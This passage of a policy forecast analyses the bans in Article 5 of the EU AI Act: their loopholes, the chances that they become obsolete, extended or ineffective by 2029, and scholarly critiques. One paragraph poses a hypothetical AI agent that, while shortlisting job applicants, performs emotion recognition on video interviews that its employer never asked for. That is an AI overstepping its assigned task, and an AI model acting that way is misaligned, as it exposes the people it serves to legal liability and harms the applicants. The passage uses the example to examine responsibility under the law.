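| Live identification by police | Use, limited by technique | "real-time" | US wiretap law, stored messages: 8.0, disputed | 5% | 8–30 |

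Of the bans in Article 5, the one on facial recognition databases is most like the autodialer definition. It covers databases built by "untargeted scraping", but a company that wants to recognise strangers could collect the faces it needs in other ways. It could buy pictures, ask users to upload photographs of their contacts, or have software search the internet for one named person at a time.

The ban on predicting crime has a similar weakness, because it applies only to predictions "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. García Majado points out that it doesn't cover systems that also use other factors, or systems that predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. A developer can avoid the ban by adding one more factor, much as Nvidia got its chips past the 2022 export rule by lowering only one of two figures. The ban also exempts systems that support a human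 assessment already based on facts about a crime, and García Majado asks how much the human then has to do.

The emotion entry implicitly depends on a technique, although its text does not mention how software infers emotions. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the entry as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover software that judges employees' moods from their typed messages. The phrase "aural acquisition" left a similar gap in American wiretap law, but this one may cause problems much sooner, because employers can already have a language model read their staff's messages.

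The ban on "real-time" identification will probably weaken more slowly. The Act counts short delays as real time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. But it applies milder rules to searches of recorded footage, and as those searches become faster and cheaper, an hour-old recording will give police much of what live identification would have.

The entries on sexual images and social scoring look safer because they describe what the offender wants. Somebody making a fake nude of a classmate wants a realistic picture of an identifiable person, and giving up either feature would defeat the purpose. The regulation's preamble defines realism by how credible the person's face, voice or body is, even in an absurd setting, and excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. The entry on child abuse material has one weakness. It takes its definition from another law, which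 could disappear as the regulations behind the American scanner ban did.

García Majado also distinguishes absolute bans from conditional ones, which apply only if a system has a certain aim or effect. The manipulation ban, for example, applies only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority that cannot prove all three has no case. A conditional ban can therefore go for years without an official misfit because nobody manages to bring a case that would expose one.

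Some gaps should not count as misfits, because they result from legislators' choices, not new technology. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets European companies sell banned systems abroad if nobody uses the output in the EU, although Parliament tried to stop such exports.

### From ten entries to one list

An entry with a 5 percent yearly chance of a first misfit has a 95 percent chance of getting through a year and a 0.95³, or 86 percent, chance of getting through three. If ten such entries fail independently, the chance that all of them get through three years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. The chance of at least one misfit is therefore:

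1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The separate figures of 2, 5 and 8 percent from the table give the same result. On average, 1.4 of the ten entries would fail within three years, so the list would probably have needed a correction by then, even with eight or nine entries still working.

The assumption that the entries fail independently is doubtful, because the same legislators negotiated all ten, the same Commission interprets them, and one court has the final say. A strict ruling on what counts as an AI system, for example, could affect every entry at once. The next table holds the average risk constant and varies how much the entries tend to fail together.

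| Assumption | Chance of at least one misfit in three years |
|---|---|
| Ten entries fail independently at 5% a year | 79% |
| All ten have the same unknown rate, equally likely to be 2% or 8% | 69% |
| Entries fail in five pairs | 54% |
| All ten fail together | 14% |

The expected number of failures is about 1.4 in every row. Correlation makes the failures cluster, so quiet periods are more common and bad years have more failures. A forecaster who sees three quiet years should not assume that the next failure will come alone.

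Another reason to lower the figure is that only two of the 26 older entries had a misfit within three years of enactment, whereas a 5 percent yearly risk would predict almost four. At the observed rate, a list of ten would have a 55 percent chance of at least one misfit in three years, even if misfits occurred independently. A reasonable forecast is a 60 percent chance that a court, an agency or a legislature documents a misfit in at least one existing entry of Article 5 by the end of 2029.

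### Extension, repeal and bans without effect

The 60 percent covers only faults in existing entries. Legislators could also add missing entries, as they did in 2026, even if all ten existing ones work perfectly.

There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that legislators will add another ban or widen an existing one by the end of 2029. They have done it once in two years, and the Commission is watching several candidates, including financial fraud and companion chatbots. But a typical EU law takes 17 months from proposal to adoption, and the European election of June 2029 will interrupt work on bills. A proposal published after 2027 probably wouldn't become law before 2030 unless a scandal sped it up, as the one over Grok did.

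Repeal or narrowing by legislation is less likely, at about 10 percent. Few companies want to campaign openly for the right to manipulate people or score their social behaviour. The most likely target is the ban on live identification, since police forces and interior ministries have a use for the technology and have already won a long list of exceptions. If a court narrowed an entry, that would count as a reinterpretation.

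A ban can also stay in the law without changing what people do. To make this checkable, the forecast counts an entry as ineffective if, by the end of 2029, an official body has reported that the banned practice continues but no authority has imposed a penalty or order under the entry. An entry that everyone obeys would not count. There is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the ten entries will be ineffective by this definition.

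The EU's ban on AI "nudification" is already a candidate. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban began to apply, that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. A day is too short to judge enforcement, but the penalties may not deter small operators much. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A website with yearly sales of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000 under the Act, though its owners may also face criminal charges.

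### What could break the comparison

These figures hold only if AI bans age roughly as older bans did. Faster technical change is the most obvious reason they might not. If it doubled the yearly risk to 10 percent, the independent calculation would give a 96 percent chance of a misfit within three years. But some entries would be affected more than others. Better image generators make fake nudes easier to produce, but a ban on fake nudes would still cover them, whereas better search tools could quickly make "untargeted scraping" unnecessary.

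Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can screen job applicants and write children's stories, and these uses raise different concerns. Rules for the model itself can rely only on technical properties such as computing use, which are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and effects instead. Article 5 mostly does this, so their argument counts more against the Act's training-compute threshold than against its bans.

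Some of the bans are still written for systems with a specific purpose. For crime prediction, facial databases, emotion recognition and biometric sorting, the ban on putting a system into service covers only systems supplied "for this specific purpose". A general assistant has no specific purpose, so enforcement may have to rely on the separate ban on use. The Act's definition of a deployer, the person or organisation using a system, excludes people who use AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who has an assistant collect images of strangers' faces as a hobby may therefore fall outside Article 5, although other laws could apply.

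AI agents, which choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves, make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose an employer asks an agent to shortlist job applicants, and the agent rates their enthusiasm from video interviews. The employer never asked for emotion recognition and may not know about it. The wording of the emotion ban does not require intent, so a court could still hold the employer responsible. But for sexual material, legislators made the deployer's purpose decisive. A court would have to decide how far each rule applies to steps that no person chose.

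The Commission's guidelines could also make some entries look more durable than they are. They interpret some entries broadly, for instance by counting recruitment as part of the "workplace". This can keep an entry useful, but national courts and the Court of Justice need not agree, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that every case needs its own assessment. As with the FCC's broad reading of the autodialer definition, quiet years that depend on guidelines are weaker evidence of durability than quiet years after a court has ruled.

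Political pressure could remove a ban from the list before the ban stops fitting the technology. *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (Defossez and Napier, 2026) describes a Polish-led push to pause parts of the Act until technical standards were ready, and a February 2025 speech in which US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. So far the pressure has mainly affected obligations that cost ordinary companies money. The regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules and reduced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their learning. It left all eight existing bans in place.

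### Is the Act built to adapt?

Defossez and Napier, who criticize the Act, concede that parts of it can change with the technology. They cite its broad definition of AI, its codes of practice, which industry can help to revise faster than legislators can revise a law, and its risk management rules, which follow the state of the art. The new ban on intimate images also ties its safeguards to the state of the art. The Commission must also review the bans every year, a duty Parliament added to the original proposal.

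Other EU law can fill some gaps in the meantime, because Article 5 leaves other prohibitions untouched. García Majado gives the example of Mercadona, a Spanish supermarket chain that used facial recognition to keep out people with restraining orders. Article 5 bans live identification only for law enforcement, but Spain's data protection authority penalised the company under data protection law. This overlap also makes Article 5 harder to judge, since a gap that another law covers may never be counted as a misfit.

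Defossez and Napier nevertheless answer the question in their title with a qualified no, and call the Act "present-locked". They mainly object that it classifies systems by their intended purpose at launch, although systems change afterwards. They imagine a customer service chatbot that starts as a minimal-risk product but six months later is flagging "problematic" customers, deciding whom to serve first and drawing on sensitive data from other systems. The Act does not automatically move it into a stricter category.

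This objection is stronger against the high-risk category than against the bans. Article 5 prohibits using a system as well as selling it, and its entries on manipulation and vulnerable people apply even if the harmful distortion of behaviour is only an "effect" of the system and not its aim. If the chatbot began to treat customers badly because of their behaviour in unrelated settings, the ban on social scoring could apply however the chatbot was classified at launch. An authority would still have to find out what the chatbot was doing, and Defossez and Napier doubt that the Act's many layers of supervision will work quickly enough.

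They also think the exceptions for live facial recognition are broad enough to "gut the prohibition", and they object to letting private companies use the technology. Like García Majado's objections to the scope of the bans, these complaints are about the legislators' choices, so they do not help to predict obsolescence.

Defossez and Napier's complaint about sexual deepfakes and child abuse material was soon outdated. Their article appeared in May 2026, and two months later legislators banned systems that produce such material. The Act did adapt quickly, but the change also fits their prediction that it would need constant reactive amendments.

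The alternatives have drawbacks too. Defossez and Napier discuss automatically moving systems into stricter categories as their capabilities grow, but admit that this would make it hard for developers to predict their obligations. They also consider expiry dates, which would burden companies and regulators with repeated reauthorisation. For a list of bans, the greater danger of an expiry date is that the whole list lapses, as the American ban on semi-automatic firearms did.

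García Majado would prefer to let the Commission, together with other bodies, change Article 5 by delegated amendment, because ordinary legislation is slow. When legislators rewrote the Act's list of delegated powers in July 2026, they gave the Commission two new powers, but neither concerns Article 5. Apart from the treaty problem, a faster procedure could also remove bans faster. García Majado notes that technical progress might one day make a banned practice compatible with fundamental rights, and an official under pressure from industry might reach that conclusion too early.

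### Signs that the forecast is wrong

If each of the ten entries has a 5 percent yearly risk of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail in a given year is about 9 percent. If that happens in 2027, forecasters should raise their risk estimate for the remaining entries. The chance of five years without any failure is about 8 percent, and such a run would be a reason to lower the estimate. But years without failures are weak evidence unless authorities are bringing cases.

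The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to publish its findings that companies broke the rules and any binding promises it accepts from them, naming the companies and any penalties. These decisions will show whether exposed words such as "solely", "untargeted" and "workplace" are being tested. If most cases end in promises, those words will remain largely untested. A question from a national court to the Court of Justice about one of them would be an early warning that an entry is in trouble.

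The Commission has to publish yearly reports on police use of live identification, based on figures from national authorities. If those figures stay close to zero while police search far more recorded footage, the term "real-time" will no longer separate the dangerous practice from the tolerable one. Somebody could check the nudification ban by repeating the count of popular websites in December 2027. If most are still open and nobody has paid a fine, the estimated 50 percent chance of an ineffective ban is too low.

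Member states may legislate against a practice missing from the EU list before the Commission identifies the gap. Italy's AI law of September 2025 introduced prison sentences for spreading unlawful deepfakes, more than nine months before the EU banned systems that make sexual deepfakes. If several member states separately outlawed the same kind of companion chatbot, an EU ban would be more likely than the 40 percent forecast. The 10 percent forecast for repeal or narrowing would also be too low if the Commission proposed deleting an entry.

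A sudden rise in misfits could also come from a change in how officials look for them. The AI Office is supposed to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for the yearly reviews, according to the Commission's first review, circulated by the Council of the EU. If a better method uncovers four gaps in one year, forecasters should check when each gap first appeared before concluding that the technology is changing faster.
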